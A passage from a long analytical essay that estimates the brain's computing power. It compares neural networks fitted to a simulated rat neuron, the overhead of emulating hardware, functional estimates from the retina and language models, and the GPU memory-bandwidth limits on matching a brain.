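Synapses mattered as well as shape. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave rat synapses to all 24 cells, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Human NMDA receptors in these models pass more current and respond more steeply to voltage. On one branch of a human cell, the response rose sharply at about 35 simultaneous inputs with human synapses, but not with rat synapses. Giving rat synapses only the human steepness, or only the human strength, raised the index slightly, so the large increase seems to need both. The human synapse data come mainly from Eyal and colleagues, and Aizenbud and colleagues cite a 2022 study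 by Testa-Silva and colleagues as contrary evidence.

The index measures the network's error, and its formula doesn't convert error into a number of operations. The two averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network's shortfall from a perfect score was about twice as large for human cells, but this doesn't show how many more operations a human neuron performs. Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* quotes a statement in which Segev called a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device", then invites readers to multiply that by 86 billion. The index can't support that calculation.

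The networks do the same amount of arithmetic for both species. Each file holds about 59 megabytes of weights, or roughly 15 million weights at four bytes each. That means 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. Even the human cell that was hardest to model scored 0.9928, above the 0.991 that Beniaguev and colleagues had treated as good enough for their rat cell. The comparison is loose because the simulated dendrites in the newer study had no active channels of their own, so they could not produce, for example, the calcium spikes behind the XOR result. But the study gives no reason to raise the whole-brain total on the ground that human neurons are special.

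### A smaller network for the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the size of their network was an upper bound, since training might have missed a smaller network that would also work. They had tried only two kinds of network, so they released their data and invited others to improve on the result.

A convolutional network has no memory, so at each step it processes the whole stretch of recent input again, with separate weights for what happened 5 milliseconds ago and what happened 6 milliseconds ago. A real neuron retains its past inputs only as present voltages and chemical concentrations, which gradually fade. Networks that carry a state from one step to the next should therefore suit the task better. In tests by Spieler and colleagues, an LSTM, a standard network of that kind, needed 266,000 weights to match the cell. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry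 with biophysically realistic neurons* combined an LSTM with a convolutional network and reproduced the uneven response of NMDA receptors.

The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron that Spieler and colleagues designed is much smaller. In each millisecond it does four things:

1. It smooths each of the 1,278 inputs over about 5 milliseconds.
2. It feeds the smoothed inputs and the current values of 20 memory units into a small network with one hidden layer of 40 units.
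3. It lets each memory unit fade at its own rate and adds the small network's output to it.
4. It reads the probability of a spike and the voltage from the memory units.

The small network has (1,278 + 20) × 40 weights going into its hidden layer and 40 × 20 coming out, for a total of 52,720. A few other parameters bring this to the 53,000 that Spieler and colleagues report. The network passes the 0.991 mark.

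A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up inputs that lie near each other on the dendrites. This replaces 1,278 inputs with 45 branch totals and cuts the number of parameters to about 8,100. A variant with 15 memory units scored 0.9915 with 5,329 parameters. The Branch-ELM depends on information about which inputs are neighbours, and ignoring the order of the inputs lowered its accuracy. Its success suggests that a plain sum is a good approximation within a branch and that the complicated computation happens afterwards, much as in the two-layer model of 2003.

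The cell is still not a point neuron. Spieler and colleagues fitted a standard point neuron with 1,280 parameters to the same data, and it scored only 0.9117. They suspect that the fitted model rarely reached its threshold, so a better fitting method might narrow the gap somewhat.

The formula for the convolutional network also works for the ELM, because the program again uses nearly every weight once per millisecond. The Branch-ELM can take less computation. All its inputs fade at the same rate, so a program can keep one running total for each branch and add a weight only when a spike arrives. That leaves the small network, which has (45 + 20) × 40 + 40 × 20 = 3,400 weights and takes about 7,000 FLOP per millisecond, including the other steps.

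The table multiplies each result by the 10¹¹ neurons of the example brain. This probably overestimates the total, since most of those neurons are cerebellar cells with few synapses, which should need much smaller networks than a large pyramidal cell. The last column therefore includes only Lennie's 19 billion cortical neurons.

| Stand-in for one neuron | Weights | FLOP/s per neuron | For 10¹¹ neurons | For the cortex alone |
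|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ |
| ELM | 53,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Branch-ELM, every input updated each millisecond | 8,100 | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Branch-ELM, inputs updated only when spikes arrive | 8,100 | 7 × 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ |
| Point neuron, every input updated each millisecond (poor fit) | 1,280 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

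All the networks except the point neuron meet the same standard of accuracy on the same cell, but the whole-brain totals differ by a factor of about 3,000. In three years the estimate fell from far above Carlsmith's range to slightly above its upper end of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the figure for the cortex alone is now at that upper end. The estimate fell because Spieler and colleagues found a kind of network that suits the problem, not because of a biological discovery, and there's no reason to think this network is the smallest possible.

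### The factor of 1,000

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow a factor of about 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons, which matches the number of artificial units in the convolutional network. But the amount of arithmetic per unit is not fixed, and they need to compare the arithmetic for a realistic neuron with the arithmetic for a simple one.

The convolutional network has nearly 8,000 times as many weights as the fitted point neuron, the ELM about 40 times as many and the Branch-ELM about 6 times as many. So the factor of 1,000 was too low for the convolutional network it came from and is much too high for the two better networks. Replacing it with 6 and dropping the separate factor of 100 for silent neurons would lower the estimate from between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP/s to between 6 × 10¹⁵ and 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

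Even the figure of 6 may include some double counting. St Jules first read the experiment as a reason to raise estimates by up to 1,000 times, but later added that Cotra's framework already assumes biological neurons are more powerful than artificial ones.

In the same discussion, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objected that the experiment measured how many artificial units it takes to imitate one biological neuron, but nobody had tested how many simulated biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network. If each kind of network is bad at imitating the other, a large number in one direction is weak evidence about which is more powerful. Irving thought this effect alone could easily account for a factor of ten.

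Irving also doubted that the factor would stay the same for larger groups of neurons. A program that imitates a million neurons needs to match only the group's output, so it may be able to ignore details that matter for predicting one cell. In principle, the factor could shrink to one. Multiplying the result for a single neuron by 10¹¹ assumes that the factor stays constant, but no experiment has measured how it changes with group size.

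### A simulated cell with random inputs

A real neuron may exceed the upper bound for the simulated cell. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the experiment compares one model with another, and that real neurons might be even more complex. A commenter in the forum discussion mentioned that neurons seem to store information through changes in which genes are active, and that the simulation leaves this out. The commenter doubted that this matters much for human intelligence, though it might for a microscopic worm with only a few hundred neurons. Such changes are slow, so they would add little arithmetic per second.

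The inputs are a bigger problem because they could bias the result in either direction. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the cell as "bombarded with random meaningless input". In a living brain, inputs come from cells that respond to related things, so many may arrive together on one branch, which can set off a local surge. Random input should cause these surges less often, so a network trained on it might need to be larger to cope with real input. But the brain may use only a small part of the range that random input covers, and a much smaller network might handle that part.

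Spieler and colleagues acknowledge that the size their model needs depends on what counts as a good fit and on what the model is for. The 0.991 mark is a convention that Beniaguev and colleagues proposed for one dataset. Nobody has shown that a brain whose cells scored 0.98 would think less well than one whose cells scored 0.99. Neurotransmitter release is so unreliable that a real neuron given the same input twice probably would not repeat its own spikes to the millisecond.

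### Hard to imitate, useful to have

Kokotajlo compared the neuron to a falling leaf. Predicting exactly where a leaf will land takes enormous computation, but for most purposes it is enough to say that it will land roughly below the branch, within a certain distance. In the same way, a brain-sized network might work well with neurons that add up their inputs and fire with a probability that depends on the sum. The commenter who mentioned genes made the same point about transistors. An engineer needs three equations with 22 parameters to describe a transistor's physical behaviour even approximately, but in a digital chip it only has to be on or off.

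St Jules replied that the experiment is still some evidence of useful complexity. If one artificial unit had been enough to imitate the neuron, the neuron would have had no extra abilities to use. The result ruled that out, which made useful complexity a little more likely. Kokotajlo agreed but thought the evidence weak, because nearly everything in biology is hard to simulate, so one would have expected the same result whether or not the complexity was useful. St Jules settled on a factor of about ten as a reasonable guess, which is close to the later estimate based on the Branch-ELM.

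ELSC's *In the Spotlight* article, from the researchers' own centre at the Hebrew University, describes the complexity as potentially available to a neuron. It leaves the question of how much the brain uses to future work. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether such units give any computational advantage.

Spieler and colleagues tested these more complicated units by training single ELM neurons to judge whether a path connects two dots in an image that the neuron receives one pixel at a time. With 150 memory units, an ELM neuron was right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With 25 memory units, close to the 20 that fit the rat cell, it was right 63 per cent of the time, and with 10 it was right 57 per cent of the time. A single unit about as complicated as the simulated neuron can therefore do somewhat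 better than guessing on this task. The test is weaker evidence about real neurons, because the training method could adjust every weight in the unit and probably has no counterpart in the brain. A more direct test would compare a network of ELM neurons with a network of simple units that uses the same total arithmetic, but Spieler and colleagues left networks of ELM neurons to future work.

### Which part of the function can learning change?

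Beniaguev and colleagues observe that if a neuron is like a seven-layer network, learning can change only the strengths of its inputs. The weights in the later layers describe how that type of cell responds, and they stay fixed whatever the animal learns. By contrast, an AI developer training a seven-layer network can adjust all of its weights.

Learning could therefore set 1,278 input strengths in the simulated rat cell, while the imitation uses 10 million weights, or several thousand in the Branch-ELM, to describe what the cell does with those inputs. Taalas's language chip is similarly divided between its built-in weights and the few a customer can add. The division may be less strict in the neuron. Spieler and colleagues cite evidence that experience changes dendritic branches as well as synapses, although neuroscientists still debate how much the branches change.

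A machine that replaces the cell must also perform the fixed part of its computation, which takes as many operations as the best available imitation needs. But if we count only operations that learning can change, most of the extra arithmetic in these networks does not qualify. The count for the brain would then stay close to the number of synaptic events, however complicated the neuron's built-in function turns out to be.

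## The cost of imitating a circuit and the cost of doing its job

The networks that researchers fitted to a simulated rat neuron imitate one part of a brain. Anyone who uses them to estimate the computation of a whole brain assumes that a machine needs a copy of every part, but a machine may be able to do what a brain can do without many of those parts. Simulation overhead is the extra computation used to imitate a device's parts instead of directly computing what the device computes. If it makes up much of the estimates of brain compute, a machine could match the brain with much less computing power than estimated.

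### Calculators and game consoles

Steven Byrnes explains the idea with a laptop and a pocket calculator in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. The laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock ticks with its own multiplier. It can also simulate every transistor in the calculator's chip as the chip multiplies the same numbers. Suppose the chip has 5,000 transistors and needs 100 ticks to multiply, and the simulation uses one operation per transistor per tick. The simulation then takes 500,000 operations to get the same answer.

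In December 2025 Byrnes added an example with real machines. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, has a processor that runs at about 3 MHz. Emulators are programs that let a PC run the console's games. Byrnes takes his figures from a 2011 article about one programmer's attempt to build a perfectly faithful emulator, which had trouble matching the console's speed on a 3 GHz PC. Earlier emulators ran the games well enough on 25 MHz PCs, though some games needed special patches and the picture was not always accurate.

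The 25 MHz figure may be too low. ZSNES, an emulator from 1997 known for running well on cheap PCs, could run some games at full speed on chips as slow as 233 MHz, according to Ars Technica's *"Super ZSNES" is a stab at a modern SNES emulator* (2026). The table includes both figures.

| Machine | Clock speed | Multiple of the console's clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Super Nintendo | 3 MHz | 1 |
| PC with a good-enough emulator, according to Byrnes | 25 MHz | about 8 |
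| PC with ZSNES, according to Ars Technica | 233 MHz | about 78 |
| PC with a faithful emulator | 3 GHz | 1,000 |

Faithful emulation therefore needs a clock 120 times as fast as good-enough emulation by Byrnes's figure, and 13 times as fast by the other figure. Both ratios understate the difference in work, because a PC processor from 2011 does more in each clock cycle than one from the 1990s.

Simulating every transistor is slower still. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used such a simulator for the MOS 6502, the processor in Carlsmith's Donkey Kong example. It simulated 1,000 of the chip's clock ticks per second, while the chip in an Atari console ran at about 1.2 million, so simulating ten seconds of play would take over three hours. A PC with a 3 GHz clock would tick three million times for every simulated tick.

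### Byrnes's route to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Byrnes asks how much computing power it would take to run an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes somebody already knows how to build such an AI and has spent a few years making it efficient. A human brain's computation should then be an upper limit, which he calculates using Carlsmith's mechanistic method with lower inputs.

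He prefers an estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵. He argues that the higher figure comes from an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and from a calculation that rounds several numbers up and gives every neuron as many synapses as a large cortical cell. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1 when neurons are weighted by their number of synapses. These figures give 10¹³ synaptic events per second, so the 10¹⁴ he settles on is ten times what his preferred figures imply. At one FLOP per event, which he also considers generous, the brain needs at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

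Byrnes then suggests dividing by a further "maybe a factor of 100", because writing the brain's learning method directly for a chip should take less computation than simulating neurons. He says he has no justification for this figure. Applying it would lower his range from 10¹³–10¹⁴ FLOP/s to 10¹¹–10¹² FLOP/s. His conclusion does not depend on it, since he keeps 10¹⁴ as a "very conservative upper bound". That is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, and he gives a 75 per cent chance that one PC with such a card would be enough.

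The emulators support the factor of 100 less than they seem to. A model that uses one FLOP per synaptic event already leaves out ion channels, receptors and the shape of the response, so it resembles a good-enough emulator more than a simulation of every transistor. It could save more computation only by leaving out synapses and neurons themselves. No emulator in the table saves computation in that way, since each needs a faster clock than the console it replaces. A closer comparison would be rewriting the game for the PC without imitating the console's processor. The calculator example does involve this kind of saving, because one multiplication on the laptop replaces the activity of thousands of transistors.

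### Programs without simulated neurons

An AI chip designer commenting on the essay estimated the brain's computing needs by counting one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) per connection every millisecond. With 68 billion neurons and 1,000 connections each, that came to 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Byrnes objected to the assumption that each neuron in a brain needs a counterpart on the chip.

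Byrnes illustrated this with a simplified model of a cortical cell, in which synapses sit in groups of ten on the dendrites. If all ten synapses in a group receive a spike at once, they set off a local surge, and a surge in any group can influence the cell. A program can describe this with an AND inside each group and an OR between groups. A weighted sum would be wasteful, because it multiplies where an AND is enough, and wrong, because it combines inputs from synapses that are too far apart to act together. By Sarpeshkar's transistor counts, one group needs about 54 transistors for its nine two-input ANDs, while ten 8-bit multipliers need about 30,000. Byrnes calls the model a caricature, and neuroscientists disagree about how separate such groups are in real cells.

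A program can also store information in a different form than a brain does. In the theory that Byrnes draws on, a brain represents a thing by activating a small, random-looking subset of a large pool of neurons. If a pattern across 10,000 neurons serves only to pick out one of a million remembered items, a program can replace it with a 20-bit serial number. Byrnes similarly suggests that a future programmer might write one function that does whatever a minicolumn (a group of about 100 closely connected cortical neurons) does, without simulating each neuron. A chip can also rely on calculations with many steps in a row, which neurons are too slow for.

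Some of these changes save storage but no arithmetic. The visual cortex seems to learn to detect edges separately for each small part of the visual field, while an image-recognition network can use one set of weights everywhere. The network still has to apply those weights at every position in the image.

A program could also save arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each fire once a second and that each has one synapse on each of the same 1,000 target cells. At one addition per synaptic event, that takes a million additions per second. If the million weights follow a pattern that lets the program work out every target's input from ten intermediate sums, it can add each spike to those sums instead, which takes 10,000 additions per second. It then needs 10,000 MACs each time it calculates the targets' inputs.

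| How often the program updates the targets | Operations per second | Compared with one addition per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
| Once a second | 20,000 | 50 times fewer |
| Every 100 milliseconds | 110,000 | 9 times fewer |
| Every millisecond | about 10 million | 10 times more |

The saving is largest if the exact timing of spikes doesn't matter, and it disappears if the program has to update the targets every millisecond. Wärnberg and Kumar found that activity in a local network varies along only about ten dimensions, which makes such a pattern plausible in real brains. But a saving of 50 or 100 times would depend on details of timing and wiring that nobody has measured.

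### Reasons to doubt the discount

If the weights follow no pattern, the program has no shortcut, because adding up 1,000 unrelated numbers always takes 999 additions. A neuron that does this by letting charge collect on its membrane may already be using the most efficient method, and a chip that replaces it has to do all the additions.

Moravec estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that a general-purpose machine may need ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task. His example was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did work that would have taken a general-purpose computer 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), although its general-purpose processors had only about 1,000 MIPS. Someone who rewrites the brain's method for a GPU might reduce the computing power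 needed by a factor of 100 by leaving out unnecessary parts, but increase it by a factor of ten by using hardware that was not designed for the job.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, replied to Byrnes with a much higher figure of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

The discount also requires knowledge that nobody has. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, writes of the human cortex that "Nobody knows how it works". There are dozens of contradictory theories about what its six or so layers do. He adds that a correct and complete theory would let people write simulations that could see, talk and reason as the cortex does, and that existing simulations are toy models. The factor of 100 is therefore a guess about a program that doesn't exist yet. His estimate could still be right, because it is about a time when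 somebody has found the method. Byrnes thinks that if his conclusion is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that AI researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and will make up for it with larger computers.

### What neuroscientists' methods found in a microprocessor

More data about the brain's parts might not reveal how it computes. Jonas and Kording tested this on the MOS 6502 chip because engineers understand it completely. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with small circuits such as adders and registers (tiny stores for one number each). Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 main transistors and could record all of them at once, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They used standard neuroscience methods to analyse the chip as it started up three games.

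Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does from what people or animals lose when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. The change made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. Those 186 belong to circuits, such as adders, that many programs use, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Testing a different set of games would probably have picked out different ones.

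The other methods were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular images. None of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting brightness. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. A search for patterns across the whole chip did find its clock and the signal that switches memory between reading and writing, but these explain little about how the chip processes information.

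The wiring diagram was enough to run the games slowly without any of this understanding. Similarly, neuroscientists might collect enough detail to simulate every neuron long before anyone knew which neurons a program could do without. The mechanistic method could then give a reliable estimate that still included a large overhead.

Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain, which is far more parallel and was designed by evolution rather than by a small team of engineers. But they saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. They also thought a good theory would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them.

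### Moravec's retina

Engineers can sometimes write a program that does a job without understanding how the brain does it. The functional method estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from such programs.

Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave each retina, and he took each one to report an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images per second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the sum was

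**1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second**

Moravec estimates that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. This total agrees with Byrnes's upper limit and falls inside Carlsmith's range, although an instruction is not the same as a FLOP.

Moravec then divided his estimate for the whole brain by its 100 billion neurons, which gives 1,000 instructions per second for each. He thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was meant for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about 1,000 neurons do together. It therefore excludes the overhead of simulating individual neurons, provided that the vision program does the retina's job.

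Scaling up from the retina to the brain again requires choosing what to count. Moravec scaled by volume. He estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons, and the brain has only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would therefore lower his total a hundredfold, to 10¹² instructions per second, with no change to the program or the retina.

Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one. He was unsure how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, and how similar the retina is to the rest of the brain. Some more recent estimates, based on deep networks that imitate retinal cells, were higher than Moravec's, but Carlsmith considered them even weaker evidence.

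The visual cortex is more typical of the brain than the retina is, but its job is harder to define. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, or 10¹¹ FLOP/s for ten pictures a second. Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18 per cent of the cortex. If the visual cortex only classified pictures, the whole cortex would need about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If classifying pictures were only 1 per cent of the visual cortex's work, because it also follows movement, judges distance and so on, the total would be 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated estimates of this kind as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is not much too low.

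Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS were about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to a game so unlike what brains evolved to do. But no independent evidence supports that fraction, and later programs needed much less hardware. Byrnes guesses that a modern chess network can beat any human with fewer than 50 million weights, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Chess is therefore a poor measure of the whole brain's computing power, because a good program can do this one job with very little computation.

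### GPT-3 and the language areas

Language models let people apply the functional method to something closer to thinking. Byrnes made the comparison in 2023 with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, while answering a criticism from Jacob Cannell. As Byrnes understood it, Cannell held that the more compactly information is stored, the more computation it takes to use. GPT-3 stores its information in far fewer weights than the brain has synapses, so on this view the brain should need much less arithmetic for the same thought.

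Byrnes tested this with a rough calculation. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. For GPT-3, he counted one forward pass through the network, which produces an output, and one backward pass, which is how such a network learns. A commenter who took Cannell's side repeated the calculation with different inputs and got the opposite result.

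| | Byrnes | The commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Language areas for 0.3 seconds | 3 × 10¹² FLOP | 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| GPT-3, forward and backward | 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Which uses less | GPT-3, by a factor of 10 | The brain, by a factor of about 3 |

Engineers usually count two FLOP per weight for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, so both passes through GPT-3's 175 billion weights take about 10¹² FLOP. That is slightly more than the commenter's figure and about three times Byrnes's. With this figure, GPT-3 uses a third as much computation as the brain if Byrnes's estimate for the brain is right, and over three times as much as the brain if the commenter's is. The commenter concluded that the two were roughly equal within the uncertainty, which seems right. The largest uncertainty is whether one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes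 as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought, which can't be determined from this calculation.

The difference was clearer for learning. The commenter estimated that a person's language areas use 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP over a billion seconds, or about 30 years. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, at least 30 times as much, and trained it on nearly 1,000 times as much language as a person encounters. A functional estimate based on running a finished model omits both the computation and the data used in training.

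The two also disagreed about whether GPT-3 and the brain's language areas do the same job. The commenter cited experiments in which activity inside language models resembled recordings from people's brains, and took this to mean that both perform mostly the same computations. Byrnes thought the experiments could not show this, since two networks with different designs can learn similar features from the same task and still differ in how much data they need and how they handle unfamiliar input.

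### The same comparison with a newer model

GPT-3 uses all of its weights for every token. Many large open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, now use only a small share of them at a time. Suppose such a model uses 40 billion weights for each token and writes 50 tokens per second:

**40 billion active weights × 2 FLOP × 50 tokens per second = 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s**

Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is 250 times the model's. Even if only a tenth of the brain does comparable work, that tenth would use 25 times as much computation as the model. The model also writes much faster than a person talks. At the pace of ordinary speech, about three tokens per second, it would need 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about 1/4,000 of the brain figure.

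Many current models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so speed alone understates the computation behind one answer. If the example model generates 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, it uses 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use in less than a second. At that rate, a person who needed an hour for the same problem would use 4,500 times as much. These figures leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and can add substantially to the model's total.

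Models of this kind can write and correct software, translate between dozens of languages, explain research papers and solve difficult mathematical problems. They do all this far better than GPT-3 did, although the example model uses less than a quarter of GPT-3's arithmetic per token. The improvement came from better designs and training, so the computation needed for a given job can fall a long way. This is the best support available for Byrnes's general claim that a program can do some of the brain's work with much less computation than counting synaptic events would suggest, though it doesn't show that the same reduction is possible for everything a brain does.

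The comparison leaves out much of what the rest of the brain is doing. A person writing an email is also seeing the room, keeping their balance, moving their fingers and noticing that someone has come in. They will remember the conversation that follows, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Byrnes regards learning on the job as essential to human intelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* gives the example of a person who starts operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and gets much better at it within a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. A functional estimate for the whole brain would need a program that can do this too, but 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s covers only the writing.

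## What memory traffic and energy add to the operation count

The example language model, which writes 50 tokens per second with 40 billion active weights, needs only about a twentieth of the arithmetic that an RTX 4090 can do. But one card could not run it at that speed because the card's memory is too slow, a limit that an operation count does not include. The program has to read each active weight from memory once per token. At one byte per weight, this takes 2 × 10¹² bytes per second, and the card's memory delivers about 10¹². The arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

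Synapses avoid this problem because each one serves a single pair of cells, so its weight can stay where the receiving cell uses it. A GPU's multiplier has to work with any weights a program supplies, so the GPU has to move every weight to it from memory. A programmable machine that replaced a brain would have to move weights this way, and FLOP/s does not measure that movement.

### Dense and sparse wiring

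Programmers write a network's connections as a matrix, a table with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving one. Each entry holds the weight of one possible connection, or zero if the two neurons do not connect. The matrix is called sparse if most entries are zero and dense if few are. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 100 of the group, nine-tenths of the million entries are zero.

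To calculate what every neuron receives at one moment, a program multiplies this matrix by a vector that lists the neurons that have just fired. It reads a million weights and uses each in one MAC, so it performs two FLOP per byte read. If it has 1,000 such vectors to process with the same weights, it can make them the columns of a second matrix. It then reads each weight once and uses it 1,000 times, so it performs hundreds of FLOP per byte.

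Engineers design GPUs for the second case. Cannell puts the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth at up to 1,000 operations per byte for Nvidia's H100. A program that multiplies a matrix by a single vector performs two FLOP per byte, so it would use about 0.2 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

A brain supplies only one vector at a time, because the neurons that fire next depend on those firing now. Language models have the same limit when they generate text. In training, the program already has the whole text and can process many positions at once, but in use it can only group requests from different users. Cannell gives the example of a model with a terabyte of shared weights and another terabyte of working memory for each conversation. To keep the arithmetic units busy, its owner would have to run about 1,000 conversations at once, which would require about 1,000 terabytes of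 working memory.

### From 10¹⁴ events to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Byrnes argued that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, so that one RTX 4090 would probably do. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second but objected that a GPU could not process them at its rated speed. This was the same person who recalculated the GPT-3 comparison, and very probably Cannell himself, who makes the same argument under his own name elsewhere. The objection runs as follows:

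1. About 10¹⁴ synapses each receive roughly one spike per second, which makes 10¹⁴ events.
2. Neurons in the cortex connect to at most one in ten of the cells around them. A dense matrix that covers this wiring has 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros.
3. The program updates the whole matrix 100 times per second, whether or not spikes have arrived. That takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The total has grown by a factor of 1,000. A factor of 10 comes from connections that do not exist, and a factor of 100 from moments when no spike arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added a similar factor of 100 for silent neurons, but they counted it as computation done by the brain, while here it is extra work for the GPU. The commenter thought the cerebellum would require even more GPU work because its wiring is sparser.

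A programmer could replace any of those zeros with another weight. Hardware that performs 10¹⁷ dense FLOP/s could therefore run any wiring among the same groups of cells, with any weights, while the brain has only the wiring it has grown. The conversion counts flexibility that a brain doesn't have and that a machine replacing it doesn't need, and it can't be used to decide whether a synaptic event should count as an operation.

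A program can skip the zeros, but it then has to store the address of each connection beside its weight. Addressing any of 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, so a one-byte weight and its address take up about six bytes, compared with ten bytes per real connection in the dense table. Connections between neighbouring cells could use shorter addresses. Nvidia's built-in sparsity helps less because it skips only half the weights.

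### How many cards would hold a brain

The commenter's second objection was about memory. If each synaptic event needs one byte, the program must read 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes per second, so the program would need 100 of them.

This figure is too low on the commenter's own assumptions. It is based on a program that reads only the weights that spikes need, whereas the figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is based on one that goes through every weight at every step. Also, 100 cards with 24 gigabytes each can store only 2.4 terabytes, while 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each need 100 terabytes. The table repeats the calculations for the H200 and for Rubin, Nvidia's data-centre GPU for 2026, which has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes per second.

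| What the cards must do | RTX 4090 | H200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one byte per synaptic event | 100 | 21 | 5 |
| Store one byte for every synapse | 4,200 | 710 | 350 |
| Read every synapse's weight 100 times per second | 10,000 | 2,100 | 500 |

Five cards can now supply the bandwidth that once took 100, but storing the weights still takes hundreds. The AI chip designer who commented on Byrnes's essay had similarly estimated that 17 H100s could supply the arithmetic at peak speed, or about 48 allowing for waste, but that holding 68 terabytes of weights would take about 960.

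Real simulations have used more than one byte per synapse. *AHaH Computing* describes an IBM simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex that used 144 terabytes for 10 trillion synapses, or about 14 bytes each. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of 5,000 Rubin cards.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that a single GPU from 2021 can do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding one network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run 1,000 copies of it together, because each weight fetched from memory can be used for every copy. That works out to one GPU per copy, but running a single copy would still take all 1,000. Adding GPUs would allow more copies without making each one faster. The copies also have to share their weights, so the saving would shrink if each one kept learning from its own experience.

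### Does the machine need a weight for every synapse?

Byrnes had anticipated part of this. He thinks a machine has to store what a brain knows, which takes far less than one byte per synapse. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* assumes that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model. Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still contain 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. By these figures, a tenth of the cortex stores about one gigabyte, and the whole cortex about ten. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about ten gigabytes.

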